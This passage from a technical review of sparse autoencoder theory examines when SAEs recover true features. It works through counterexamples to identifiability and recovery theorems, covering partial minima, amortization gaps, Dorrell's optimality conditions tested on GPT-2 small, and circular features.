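Feature 1 gives (½, ½) + (½, −½) = (1, 0), and feature 2 gives (½, ½) + (−½, ½) = (0, 1). Both reconstructions are perfect, but every atom is at least 45 degrees from both true features, and latent 1 fires on both features. The approximation does not cause this. When both features are active, with strengths a > b, latents 1 and 2 equal a + b and a − b, and the reconstruction is (a, b). The error is zero on every input.

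Any data set has solutions like this if the SAE has at least 2d latents. The SAE can use two latents for each of d perpendicular axes, one for the positive half and one for the negative half. With ReLU, these latents reconstruct every vector perfectly, whatever features generated it. In 768 dimensions, this takes only 1,536 latents. Any rotation of the axes works equally well, so there are infinitely many such dictionaries.

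The introduction to the December version of the paper claims to prove that "global minima correspond to correct feature recovery", but the revised version concludes that training is underdetermined, with zero-loss solutions that recover no interpretable features. The theorems support the revised claim. Under Theorem 3.3, the true features can be one of the minima if there are no positive overlaps or σ prevents the leaks, but Theorem 3.4 allows many other minima. Tang and colleagues respond with feature anchoring, which ties some latents to already known directions.

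### What a sparsity constraint adds

These results concern reconstruction error alone, but SAE training always includes some pressure towards sparse codes. Top-1 allows only one atom per input, which rules out the three-latent example. For feature 1, latents 1 and 2 tie, and keeping either one leaves a squared error of ½. More generally, zero loss on single features requires an atom along every true direction. The decoder then recovers the features, but the encoder weights are not uniquely determined. For instance, the row (1, ½) detects feature 1 as well as (1, 0) does, provided the other latent has the row (0, 1).

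The protection disappears if k is too large. Top-2 reconstructs every input perfectly with the three-latent example, which never uses more than two latents at once, and also with the true features. The two dictionaries therefore have the same loss, even if only one feature is ever active.

An L1 penalty also rules out the example when features occur alone. If atoms have length one, the L1 norm of a code is at least the length of the reconstruction, and the two are equal only if all the active atoms point the same way. The lowest L1 norm for reconstructing a single feature therefore comes from using an atom that points along it. In the example, the true dictionary's code for either feature has an L1 norm of 1. The alternative dictionary, with its atoms rescaled to length one, needs two latents with values of 0.71, for an L1 norm of 1.41.

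Features that occur together change this comparison. Suppose a share s of inputs has both features active with strength 1, and the rest have only one active. The true dictionary then has an average L1 norm of 1 + s. The rival dictionary's norm is always 1.41, because latent 1 can reconstruct the pair by itself. Once s is above 0.41, the L1 penalty is lower for the wrong dictionary, much as with the reversed triangle.

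*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) argues more broadly that the sparse reconstruction objective can itself cause several failures of recovery, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. In its model, where features have non-negative strengths, merged and split features result from the objective itself. Absorption instead arises step by step, as the atoms selected earlier change what remains to be reconstructed.

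### Recovery with tied weights

The idea of treating features one at a time comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*. They study a simpler SAE with no offsets, no sparsity penalty and tied weights, meaning that each latent's encoder row is also its decoder column. They give three conditions for recovery: the true features are extremely sparse, the SAE uses an activation rule such as ReLU or TopK, and it has at least as many latents as there are true features. They argue that the true features minimize the loss under these conditions. They also claim that this minimum is unique up to the order of the latents if there are exactly as many latents as true features.

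For ReLU, the argument also requires every pair of true features to have an inner product of zero or less. The first part of the proof considers inputs with one active feature, which make up nearly all non-zero inputs under extreme sparsity. The active feature's latent outputs the feature's strength, and all other latents receive zero or a negative number, which ReLU sets to zero. This is the no-leakage case of Theorem 3.3. The reconstruction is exact, so no other dictionary can have a lower loss on these inputs.

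The condition on inner products limits superposition severely, because at most 2d such directions fit in d dimensions. In one dimension there is room for two, one positive and one negative. In d dimensions, pick one of the directions, w, and remove from every other direction its component along w. For two of the others, u and v, the inner product changes from ⟨u, v⟩ to

⟨u, v⟩ − ⟨u, w⟩⟨v, w⟩

Neither ⟨u, w⟩ nor ⟨v, w⟩ is positive, so their product is at least zero and the new inner product still isn't positive. Of the other directions, only −w can become zero, and the rest now lie in d − 1 dimensions. Each dimension therefore adds at most two directions.

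In 768 dimensions, the limit is 1,536 features, so the ReLU result can't apply to the example with 4,096. It also doesn't apply to Cui and colleagues' synthetic experiment, which puts 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. In that experiment, the average number of true features that activated each latent fell as the features became sparser. This trend agrees with the theory but doesn't test the theorem. Top-1 avoids the limit because it drops positive overlaps as well as negative ones.

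The uniqueness claim has a more serious problem. Cui and colleagues work out the proof for two perpendicular features and then assert the result for all dictionaries that meet the conditions. A counterexample in two dimensions has the four true features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose inner products are all zero or negative. Its four latents are these features rotated by 45 degrees. For the feature (1, 0), the latents (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both have the value 1/√2, and together they reconstruct it exactly. By symmetry the same holds for the other three features, so the loss is zero even though no latent matches a true feature.

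Elhage and colleagues' tiny networks learned this same opposite-pair arrangement, and Cui and colleagues take their model of superposition from that work. The counterexample is consistent with Cui and colleagues' existence result, since the true features still minimize the loss, but zero loss doesn't show that the SAE has recovered them.

Cui and colleagues also argue that extreme sparsity is necessary. Their 2025 example has the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with the first two active at strength 1. They give the resulting code as (1, 0, 0), but the dot products are 1, 1 and −1, so ReLU returns the correct code (1, 1, 0). The problem does appear when the second and third features are active with strengths 1 and 0.5. They partly cancel, which gives the activation (0, 0.5) and the code (0, 0.5, 0), in which the second feature has half its true strength and the third is missing.

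The revised paper, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), emphasizes these failures and concludes that SAEs generally do not fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Cui and colleagues call the two effects shrinking and vanishing, and note that shrinking can change which latent is most active. If the first feature in the example is also active, with strength 0.7, it has a larger value in the code than the second feature, even though its true strength is lower.

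### Reweighting the reconstruction error

Cui and colleagues propose a partial remedy, based on the difference between reconstructing activations and recovering strengths. Suppose a tied SAE has the true features as its atoms, and let e be the list of errors in its estimates of their strengths. With the true directions as the columns of W, the reconstruction error is ‖We‖², while the error in recovery is ‖e‖². The gap between them is

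eᵀ(WᵀW − I)e

The matrix in the middle has zeros on its diagonal and the overlaps between features everywhere else. When overlaps are negative, errors in different features can cancel in the reconstruction. In the opposite pair with strengths 1 and 0.5, the SAE underestimates each strength by 0.5. The recovery error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, but the reconstruction error is zero.

The remedy multiplies each coordinate of the reconstruction error by a weight before squaring it. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of these weights, the gap becomes

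eᵀ(WᵀΓ²W − I)e

and suitable weights may make it smaller. Cui and colleagues recommend weights near 1 for coordinates that mostly carry one feature and lower weights for coordinates that mix several. Nobody can observe this directly in a real model, so they use a coordinate's variance, raised to a power α, as a stand-in. Squared error already puts more emphasis on coordinates with high variance, and these weights increase that emphasis.

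No choice of weights can remove the gap under superposition, because WᵀΓ²W has rank at most d and so can't equal the identity matrix for more than d features. For the opposite pair, the reconstruction error is zero in every coordinate and stays zero under any weights, so the loss still doesn't penalize the errors in the two strengths.

Weighting might still help with errors that do affect the reconstruction. In the synthetic experiment, it gave more accurate estimates of the true strengths when features were relatively dense, with a similar reconstruction error. Cui and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with k = 32 and 32 times as many latents as dimensions, and ran an automated interpretability test that measured how accurately a language model predicted where each latent fires. With α = 1, accuracy rose in all 12 layers, by 3.8 percentage points on average and at most 6.9.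 With α = 0.5, it fell slightly in two layers. The latents became easier to describe with α = 1, but this could happen without better recovery, for example if the weighted SAE represents less of the information in coordinates that mix many features.

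## Whether training reaches the true features

Even if the true features have the lowest loss, training can fail to find them. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes that lower the loss. It stops where no small change lowers the loss further, which can be far from the weights with the lowest loss.

### Biconvexity and partial minima

The difficulty already appears with one feature, one latent and one dimension. Let u be the encoder weight and v the decoder weight, both non-negative, and let the feature have strength 1. The reconstruction is uv, so the loss is

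(1 − uv)²

The settings (u, v) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of 0.32. A convex function can't rise between two of its minima, so this loss isn't convex, and the usual guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimum doesn't apply. But the loss is biconvex, meaning that it is convex in each weight when the other is fixed, in this case a parabola.

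A partial minimum is a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. Here (0, 0) is a partial minimum because the loss stays at 1 if either u or v is zero, whatever the other's value, so only raising both together lowers it.

Tang and colleagues extend this to whole SAEs. An activation pattern lists, for each latent, the true features that make it fire when they occur alone. While the pattern is fixed, every entry of the code is either zero or a linear function of the encoder weights. The approximate loss, which counts only inputs with one active feature, is therefore biconvex within each pattern (Theorem 3.2). The loss as a whole is piecewise biconvex because its formula changes with the pattern. Two perpendicular features and two ReLU latents allow 16 patterns, only two of which give each feature its own latent.

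### One latent for two features

Their main example has two equally common features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two latents and the Top-1 rule. Latent 1 has the encoder row (1, 1) and the atom (½, ½), and all of latent 2's weights are zero. Latent 1 has the value 1 on either feature, so the reconstruction is always (½, ½). Each feature contributes a squared error of ½, for a total loss of 1, while the true features would give a loss of zero.

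Latent 1 can't improve on this by itself. Give it any row (a, b) with positive entries, so that it has the value a on feature 1 and b on feature 2. The best atom for that row is (a, b)/(a² + b²), and the squared errors are

b²/(a² + b²) and a²/(a² + b²)

These always add up to 1, so a whole range of settings for the latent are equally good, from an even mix of the features to a near-perfect match with one of them. Even an exact match with feature 1 leaves a loss of 1, because nothing represents feature 2. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't push latent 1 to separate the features.

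Lowering the loss requires using latent 2. If latent 1 has the row (1, 0), latent 2 could take the row (0, t) and the atom (0, t), and the loss would be (1 − t²)², which falls from 1 to 0 as t grows from 0 to 1. But a silent latent gets no gradient, because changing its atom has no effect while its value is zero, and a small change to its row usually leaves it silent. For example, when latent 1 has the row (1, 1), latent 2 needs a value above 1 for Top-1 to select it on either feature.

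Plain ReLU has the same problem. A latent with the row (−1, −1) is inactive on both features and stays inactive after any small change to the row. If both rows start in random directions, each has a one in four chance of being inactive on both features. A single working latent leaves a loss of at least 1, so training fails from at least 44% of starts. With eight latents, the chance that fewer than two are active at the start is 0.04%. Extra latents make training easier, but they also allow dictionaries that reach zero loss without recovering any features. In 768 dimensions, a random row is almost never inactive on all of 4,096 features, so a ReLU latent without an offset could die only during training.

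### How common such traps are

Theorem 3.6 generalizes the example to patterns in which every feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent fires on several features. According to the theorem, if some encoder can produce such a pattern, there is a partial minimum with that pattern and a loss above zero. Tang and colleagues conclude that such minima are pervasive.

The proof has a gap because it shows only that rescaling an encoder row doesn't lower the loss, while changing the row's direction might. Changing the direction does lower the loss if feature 1 has twice the weight of feature 2 in the loss. For the row (1, 1), the best atom is then (⅔, ⅓), and for that atom the best row is (1.2, 0.6). Each further round of adjusting the atom and then the row doubles the ratio of the row's first entry to its second. No setting that mixes the features is a partial minimum, so the theorem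 is false for this pattern. The latent ends up matching the more common feature, and the other feature is lost as long as latent 2 stays inactive.

The approximate loss leaves out inputs where both features are active, and these inputs can bring the mixing back. A single latent reconstructs best when it points in the direction along which the activations have the largest average squared length. If two equally common features sometimes occur together, that direction is (1, 1), so the valley slopes towards an even mix of the two.

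The theorem also doesn't establish how often gradient descent stops at a partial minimum. Some partial minima are unstable. At (0, 0) in the one-dimensional example, a small random increase in both weights is enough to start the descent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee about where gradient methods end up. Their evidence from a real model is indirect. Resampling, which restarts dead latents, lowered the final loss of an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

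### Guarantees from a good starting point

Positive results about simple learning rules go back to *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015). Arora and colleagues wanted to explain why simple methods that alternate between updating the codes and the dictionary worked better in practice than algorithms with proofs. One of the rules they analyse is close to an SAE. It multiplies each input by the transpose of the current dictionary and sets small values to zero. It then moves each atom in the direction of the average reconstruction error on the inputs where the atom was active, flipping the error's sign where the atom's value was negative.

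Their proof compares this rule with the easier problem of finding the dictionary when the true codes are known, which is ordinary least squares and therefore convex. The algorithm has to estimate the codes, but if every atom is already close to a true feature, the threshold almost always picks the right features with the right signs. Each step then moves the dictionary in roughly the same direction as a step on the convex problem. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it is of order √(k/d), and a more elaborate rule removes most of what remains.

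The atoms have to start within a small constant times 1/log d of the true features. In 768 dimensions, a constant of 1 would require a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the best match for a feature among 4,096 random directions has a similarity of only about 0.13. Arora and colleagues therefore find the starting dictionary with a separate procedure that compares pairs of inputs. Like the 2013 algorithm by Arora, Ge and Moitra, the method needs very sparse codes and strengths that average zero.

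### Recovery from random weights

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a result that starts from random weights. They model each activation as a non-negative combination of n true features and make four main assumptions:

- The number of active features per input stays constant as n grows.
- Features are not faint: the average strength of an active feature doesn't shrink as n grows.
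- Of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature is far below 1/√n.
- The directions are nearly perpendicular.

For 4,096 features, the limit of 1/√n is 1.6%. With 40 active features chosen independently, the share would be about 1%, not far below the limit. The earlier example of a keyword that appears only in Python code completely violates the condition.

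Chen and colleagues define identifiability in a way that allows features to split. Another dictionary may have more atoms than there are true features, as long as the atoms fall into one group per true feature and a non-negative combination of each group nearly reproduces that feature. They prove that data meeting their conditions determine the features in this sense. Unlike most earlier theorems, theirs does not assume that the number of features is known or that feature strengths are random.

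The theorem compares the true dictionary only with other dictionaries that meet the same conditions. In the earlier example where three latents reconstructed two features perfectly, latent 2 never fired on a single feature without latent 1. That violates the limit on co-occurrence, so the theorem doesn't cover this dictionary, but SAE training isn't restricted to dictionaries that meet the conditions.

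#### The algorithm

Bias adaptation trains the weights by gradient descent on the reconstruction error but adjusts the offsets by a separate rule. Each latent has a target for how often it should fire. The algorithm lowers the offset of a latent that fires more often than its target and raises the offset of one that almost never fires, checking every 50 steps in the language-model experiments. A silent latent can therefore recover without a gradient. The method has no L1 penalty to cause shrinkage.

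The full version, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), divides the latents into groups with different targets, so that some can learn common features and others rare ones. By default, it has ten groups with targets from 10% down to 0.1%.

#### What the theorem covers

The recovery theorem applies to a simpler algorithm with one group and a fixed offset, and it assumes that the true directions are random. The algorithm replaces ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus. Softplus is never exactly zero, so its latents never lose their gradient completely. Chen and colleagues also make each latent's contribution to the reconstruction negligibly small, so the latents don't affect one another during training.

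A latent's row starts out random, so it is slightly closer to some features than to others. Under these conditions, training amplifies that difference. Because the offset is negative, the latent responds strongly only to inputs that have an unusually large dot product with its row, and these are more likely to contain the features the row is already close to. Each step moves the row towards a weighted average of those inputs. With high probability, after a constant number of steps, every true feature has at least one latent that points almost exactly along it.

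This requires a suitable offset. For 4,096 features, the offset must make a random ReLU latent fire on roughly 0.002% to 0.2% of inputs. The features must also be about equally common, up to logarithmic factors.

The required number of latents is large. Let h be a strength that a feature reaches on a reasonable share of the inputs that contain it, when the squared strengths on each input add up to one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem needs at least

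n^(1 + 1/(2h²))

latents. If three features of equal strength are active, h is 1/√3 and the exponent is 2.5. For 4,096 features, that is about a billion latents. Even in the best case, h = 1, it is 262,144, and the theorem promises a match for only 4,096 of them. It doesn't say what the others learn or how to tell them apart.

When Chen and colleagues let the latents interact in simulations, they recovered all the features with far fewer latents than the theorem requires. They explain that once one latent reconstructs a feature, little of that feature remains in the error, so training does less to push other latents toward it.

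The co-occurrence condition seems to matter more. In a test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active features per input and 2,048 latents, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, or 6.25% for n = 256 features.

#### Tests on a language model

Chen and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. At equal sparsity, GBA reconstructed about as well as TopK and better than an L1 penalty. The number of groups had little effect on GBA's results as long as there were at least ten and the highest target was high enough.

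As a substitute for a recovery test, Chen and colleagues compared three runs with different random starts. They counted a latent as consistent if the other two runs each had a latent with a similar direction. GBA was more consistent than TopK, but the L1 penalty beat GBA in three of four comparisons. The comparisons covered only the latents with the highest peak activations or the most selective responses, at most 0.3% of all latents (about 200). The experiment therefore supports GBA as a practical method, but it doesn't show that GBA recovers most features of a language model.

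### The limits of a one-layer encoder

An SAE's encoder computes each code in a single pass instead of searching for the best one, so its codes can be less accurate even after perfect optimization. This loss of accuracy is called the amortization gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) gives two conditions for a gap of zero: the encoder must be expressive enough to return an optimal code for every activation, and it must be trained well enough to do so.

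O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE's encoder is not expressive enough to recover the right codes when there are more features than dimensions (d) and at least two features can be active together. They assume that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, so the codes are recoverable in principle. They argue that the encoder's values before the activation rule can vary in at most d dimensions, while the codes need more.

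An encoder cannot return every strength exactly if the number of features n is larger than the dimension d and any two features can occur together. Suppose it did. When feature i is active, latent i must equal its strength, so the dot product of latent i's row with wᵢ must be 1. Adding some of feature j must not change latent i's value, so the row must also be perpendicular to wⱼ. The matrix of dot products between all rows and all true directions would then be the identity matrix, which has rank n. This is impossible because the rows and directions are d-dimensional, which limits the matrix's rank to d. The argument covers ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, because each of them returns either zero or the value the encoder computed.

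In the triangle example, latent 1's row would have to be perpendicular to both w₂ and w₃. Only the zero vector is, and it can't detect w₁. Yet if at most two features are active, a simple formula gives the exact strength of feature 1 for an activation (x₁, x₂):

max(0, x₁ + |x₂|/√3)

For w₁ + w₂ = (½, √3/2), it gives 1, whereas the simple encoder gave ½. A single linear layer can't compute the absolute value, but a network with one hidden layer can.

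The gap grows with the number of active features. Suppose there are 4,096 random feature directions in 768 dimensions, 40 features are active at strength 1, and the encoder rows are the true directions. Interference then adds random errors of about 0.23 to every latent's value. A threshold of 0.5 would select nearly all of the 40 active features, but also about 58 inactive ones. TopK with k = 40 would select about 36 active features and 4 inactive ones. Without noise, the code with the smallest L1 norm would almost always have all 40 strengths exactly right.

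This doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues' guarantee, which applies to much sparser codes and doesn't require exact strengths. O'Neill and colleagues also distinguish their result, which covers all k-sparse codes, from guarantees for particular distributions.

One study compared a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with other encoding methods on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active on each input. The score was the average correlation between learned features and the true features they were matched to. Given the true codes as training targets, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer, scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. This difference was larger in a test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. Given the true dictionary, MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE. Searching for the best code for each input, starting from the SAE's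 code, scored highest.

Sparse coding searches for a code throughout training. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, its codes scored over 10% higher than the SAE's. The MLP's codes were only slightly better than the SAE's, but sparse coding and the MLP both learned dictionaries that scored about 10% higher than the SAE's. The encoder's limits can therefore affect which atoms an SAE learns, as well as how it uses them.

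These numbers may not apply to current SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues did not test TopK or JumpReLU, and they drew the strengths from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU latent can't output a negative strength, which may explain part of sparse coding's advantage. They also tried a more expressive encoder on GPT-2, and the encoder's latents scored higher on an automated interpretability test.

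Replacing an SAE's encoder after training may be too late to improve its codes. In the experiment where the dictionary was unknown, O'Neill and colleagues also kept the SAE's learned dictionary and searched for a better code for each input. These codes scored about the same as the SAE's own, although the same kind of search had done best when given the true dictionary.

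## What an optimal dictionary does with data that break the assumptions

Recovery theorems start from a model of the data, such as sparse features that occur independently, and language data fit these models poorly. A different approach makes no assumption about where the activations came from and works out what any dictionary with the lowest loss must look like. It can show which odd-looking latents are products of the loss. Dorrell does this for the loss with an L1 penalty,

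‖x − Dz − b‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

averaged over all inputs, with non-negative codes and atoms of length one. There is no encoder, so the code for an input can be any non-negative vector. This is the ideal problem that an SAE approximates. Because of the factor 2, latents here underestimate their features by λ, not λ/2.

### A condition on pairs of latents

If a small change to a dictionary lowers the loss, the dictionary isn't optimal. One small change shifts part of latent 2's contribution to the reconstruction onto latent 1. It adds εz₂ to latent 1 on every input and replaces the atom w₂ with w₂ − εw₁. These two steps cancel in the reconstruction but change the L1 norm. Latent 1's average rises by εm, where m is latent 2's average. The new w₂ has a length of about 1 − ε cos θ, where cos θ is the cosine similarity of the two atoms, and rescaling it to length one lowers latent 2's average by εm cos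 θ. The average L1 norm therefore rises by εm(1 − cos θ).

The offset b can pay for this, because it carries no penalty. If latent 1 is now above zero on every input, b can absorb its lowest value. That value comes from an input where latent 1 used to be off, and it equals ε times the smallest value of latent 2 on such inputs. The change therefore lowers the loss if this smallest value is above m(1 − cos θ). The same argument with a negative ε uses the largest value. At an optimum, then,

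min z₂/m ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ max z₂/m

where the minimum and maximum cover only the inputs on which latent 1 is off. Dorrell's full condition treats all the other latents together. The list of their values of 1 − cos θ must lie in the convex hull of their codes on those inputs, with each latent divided by its average. In other words, it must be a weighted average of those codes.

Independent sparse features easily satisfy the condition. Suppose two latents each fire on 10% of inputs, independently and always with strength 1. While latent 1 is off, latent 2 is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, which is ten times its average, so the condition allows 1 − cos θ to be anything from 0 to 10. Since 1 − cos θ is always between 0 and 2, the pair is stable at any angle.

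An optimal dictionary can fail to separate two latents that are never off together. Suppose that whenever latent 1 is off, latent 2 has between 0.5 and 3 times its average value. Separating them then requires 1 − cos θ to be at least 0.5, so their atoms must be at least 60 degrees apart. At smaller angles, partly mixing the latents gives a lower loss than keeping them separate. Strong correlation doesn't prevent separation if both latents are off on some inputs and each sometimes fires strongly without the other. Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries on data of these kinds, and the latents mixed the two sources only at angles that violated the condition.

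Mutually exclusive categories, such as kinds of animal, also pass when their atoms are perpendicular and some inputs belong to no category. They pass whatever the angle between their atoms if, for each category, the others together occur on at most half of the inputs. A latent fails if it fires only when another latent fires, unless the two atoms point the same way. This failure is the starting point for explaining feature absorption.

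### What can stay in the residual

The residual is the part of an activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature that occurs with strength a on a share p of inputs, independently of the existing latents. The offset already covers the feature's average, so on those inputs a strength of (1 − p)a is missing. If an atom has cosine similarity c with the feature, having its latent fire a little whenever the feature occurs lowers the loss if c(1 − p)a is above λ. The feature can therefore stay in the residual only if its cosine similarity with every atom is at most λ/((1 − p)a).

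Dorrell calculates a λ of about 2.3 for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. At this value, a missing feature with strength 10 that occurs on 1% of tokens could stay in the residual if its cosine similarity with every atom were below 0.23. Random directions in 768 dimensions usually meet this condition, so the residual can contain strong features as well as faint ones and noise, at least until an unused latent learns them.

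The result changes if the missing feature and a latent are dependent. If the feature occurs only when the latent fires, the dictionary is unstable at almost any angle between their directions, even a right angle, and an optimal dictionary mixes the feature into the latent's atom. Dorrell also considers a weaker dependence, in which a "yellow" feature is strong only in daytime scenes and weak otherwise. This feature destabilizes a "daytime" latent only if their directions point away from each other.

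### One dense variable, two latents

Sun and colleagues, whom Dorrell cites, found that some latents for Google's Gemma 2 fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. These latents come in pairs with opposite atoms, and the pairs disappear if the activation rule allows negative values. A reader of the dictionary could easily mistake each pair for two concepts.

Dorrell explains the pairs by solving the problem for one-dimensional data. With exact reconstruction, one latent covers values above the offset b and another covers values below it, so the activations for an input x have an L1 norm of |x − b|. The average L1 norm is lowest when b is the median. If a variable is 0 on 60% of inputs and 1 on the rest, the median is 0, and one latent that fires on 40% of inputs is enough. If the variable is instead 0 on 30% of inputs, 1 on 40% and 2 on 30%, the median is 1. One latent could still reconstruct the data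 with b = 0, at an average L1 norm of 1. Setting b = 1 lowers the average to 0.6 by using two latents with opposite atoms, each firing on 30% of inputs.

For small λ, a variable that is above its minimum on less than half of the inputs gets one latent, and a more active one gets two. Neither member of a pair fires on more than half of the inputs, which matches Sun and colleagues' upper limit. A cluster of extreme values doesn't justify a third latent, because one dimension has only two directions. When Dorrell optimized ten latents on such data, two were active. A ReLU encoder can compute these codes exactly, so in one dimension the result also holds for a real SAE.

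### Wider dictionaries keep splitting

In the earlier example with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), a single atom along (1, 1) reconstructed the pair at a lower L1 norm than the two true atoms. If the strengths are 1 and 0.5 instead of equal, the single atom that gives the lowest norm points in a different direction. Whenever two different atoms are active on an input, a single atom pointing straight from b to the reconstruction would give a lower norm. The true features are therefore no longer optimal in a dictionary of unlimited size, because each combination of features gets its own latent.

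In this limit, at most one latent fires on each input, and inputs share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from b. For small λ, b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Inputs within λ of b get a code of zero. Dorrell tried this on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data. The dictionary used only four of its 30 latents, one for each arm.

Dorrell concludes that splitting can end, because further latents are no use once every ray has one. A locally optimal dictionary has reached this point if no input has a residual longer than λ. Adding latents then can't lower the loss, and the solution is a global optimum. But activations that combine dozens of features at varying strengths would rarely share a ray, so for a language model, splitting might continue until there are almost as many latents as training tokens. Making the dictionary wider doesn't lead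 to a final list of concepts, so its size partly determines which concepts appear.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The training text was OpenWebText, and the check used a sample of about 65,000 tokens from the same dataset. Some 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of these tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, again without a violation. Dorrell also tested each of the 25 latents closest to failing against up to 100 others at once, and all 25 passed.

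Dorrell then applied the same SAE to activations it was not trained on, starting with other layers.

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Higher reconstruction error doesn't always mean more violations. At layer 10, the SAE reconstructs worse than a constant guess, yet only three pairs fail. At layer 6, a single latent is involved in 18 of the 22 violations. At layer 8, this latent fires on 6% to 38% of tokens near the start of a text, but at layer 6 it fires on all of them, so other latents that fire only near the start never fire without it.

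Violations also appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code, but not on English Wikipedia. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, so it fires on much of a French article, including every token where a latent for words like "as" fires. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces fires on indentation, and a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary text also fires on indentation, but only when it is nested.

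Passing the test is weak evidence that a dictionary is optimal. If a latent fires on 1% of tokens with a steady strength, its value when it fires is 100 times its average over all tokens, while 1 − cos θ is never above 2. The latent therefore satisfies the upper limit if it fires at that strength on just one token where the other latent is off. The test mainly detects latents that fire only on tokens where another latent also fires, so it is more useful as a quick warning that an SAE no longer suits the data, such as when someone applies an SAE trained on English prose to code.

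The conditions behind the test are necessary but not sufficient, so a poor dictionary can meet all of them. They also assume an L1 penalty and the best possible code for every input, and a one-layer encoder generally can't compute that code.

### What the encoder can detect

The encoder also restricts which concepts a latent can detect. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this using a latent's receptive field, the set of activations on which it fires. For ReLU and JumpReLU, that set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can respond to just one concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent fires only when its value is among the k largest, so its receptive field can have a more flexible shape. But without offsets, multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, so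 TopK can only separate concepts that differ in direction.

Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on two-dimensional data in which each concept was a cluster of points. Some clusters were far from the origin and easy to separate from the others with a straight line, while those closer in were impossible to separate that way. They scored latents by F1, which combines the fraction of a concept's points that activate a latent with the fraction of the latent's activations that belong to that concept. ReLU and JumpReLU reached the maximum of 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

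A fixed k causes a separate problem when some concepts need more dimensions than others. In a second experiment, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and mostly avoided this failure.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that measures an activation's distance from learned reference points and lets the number of active latents vary. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster and had the most selective latents on activations from DINOv2, a vision model. However, the researchers focused on mutually exclusive concepts. In superposition, many features add up on one input, and the sum may be far from the reference point of any of them. These experiments support the claim that the encoder affects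 what an SAE finds, but they don't show that SpaDE would recover features in superposition.

### Circles and curved surfaces

Some concepts may not have a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be one feature that splits into two independent ones. A feature whose values lie on a circle is irreducible, because knowing one coordinate of a point narrows the other to at most two values, however the axes are turned.

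To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms with similar directions and examined the reconstructions from each group. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. They then asked two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as which day is two days from Monday. In early layers, changing the position on the circle and replacing the rest of the activation with an average changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation. The models therefore use the circle for this task. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether the models contain few or the method misses them.

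An L1 penalty favours dividing a circle among many latents. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with b at its centre and n evenly spaced atoms. The lowest average L1 norm for exact reconstruction is

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

This is 1.65 for three atoms, 1.27 for four, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for sixteen. It approaches 1, the value when every point has its own atom. Each additional atom helps, but the gain soon becomes tiny, so a latent will often be more useful for representing another concept.

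*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes for curved features. In capture, a few atoms span the feature's subspace and together reconstruct all of it. In shattering, different atoms cover separate pieces. In dilution, many redundant atoms overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole feature. The paper's theorem guarantees capture for a feature in a k-dimensional subspace if k atoms span that subspace, the reconstruction error is small and the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2, so the coherence must be below 1/3. But the theorem assumes an ideal sparse decoder, and the earlier example of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions suggests that low coherence is the easier condition to meet. The SAE also has to learn atoms that span the subspace, although the loss favors adding more.

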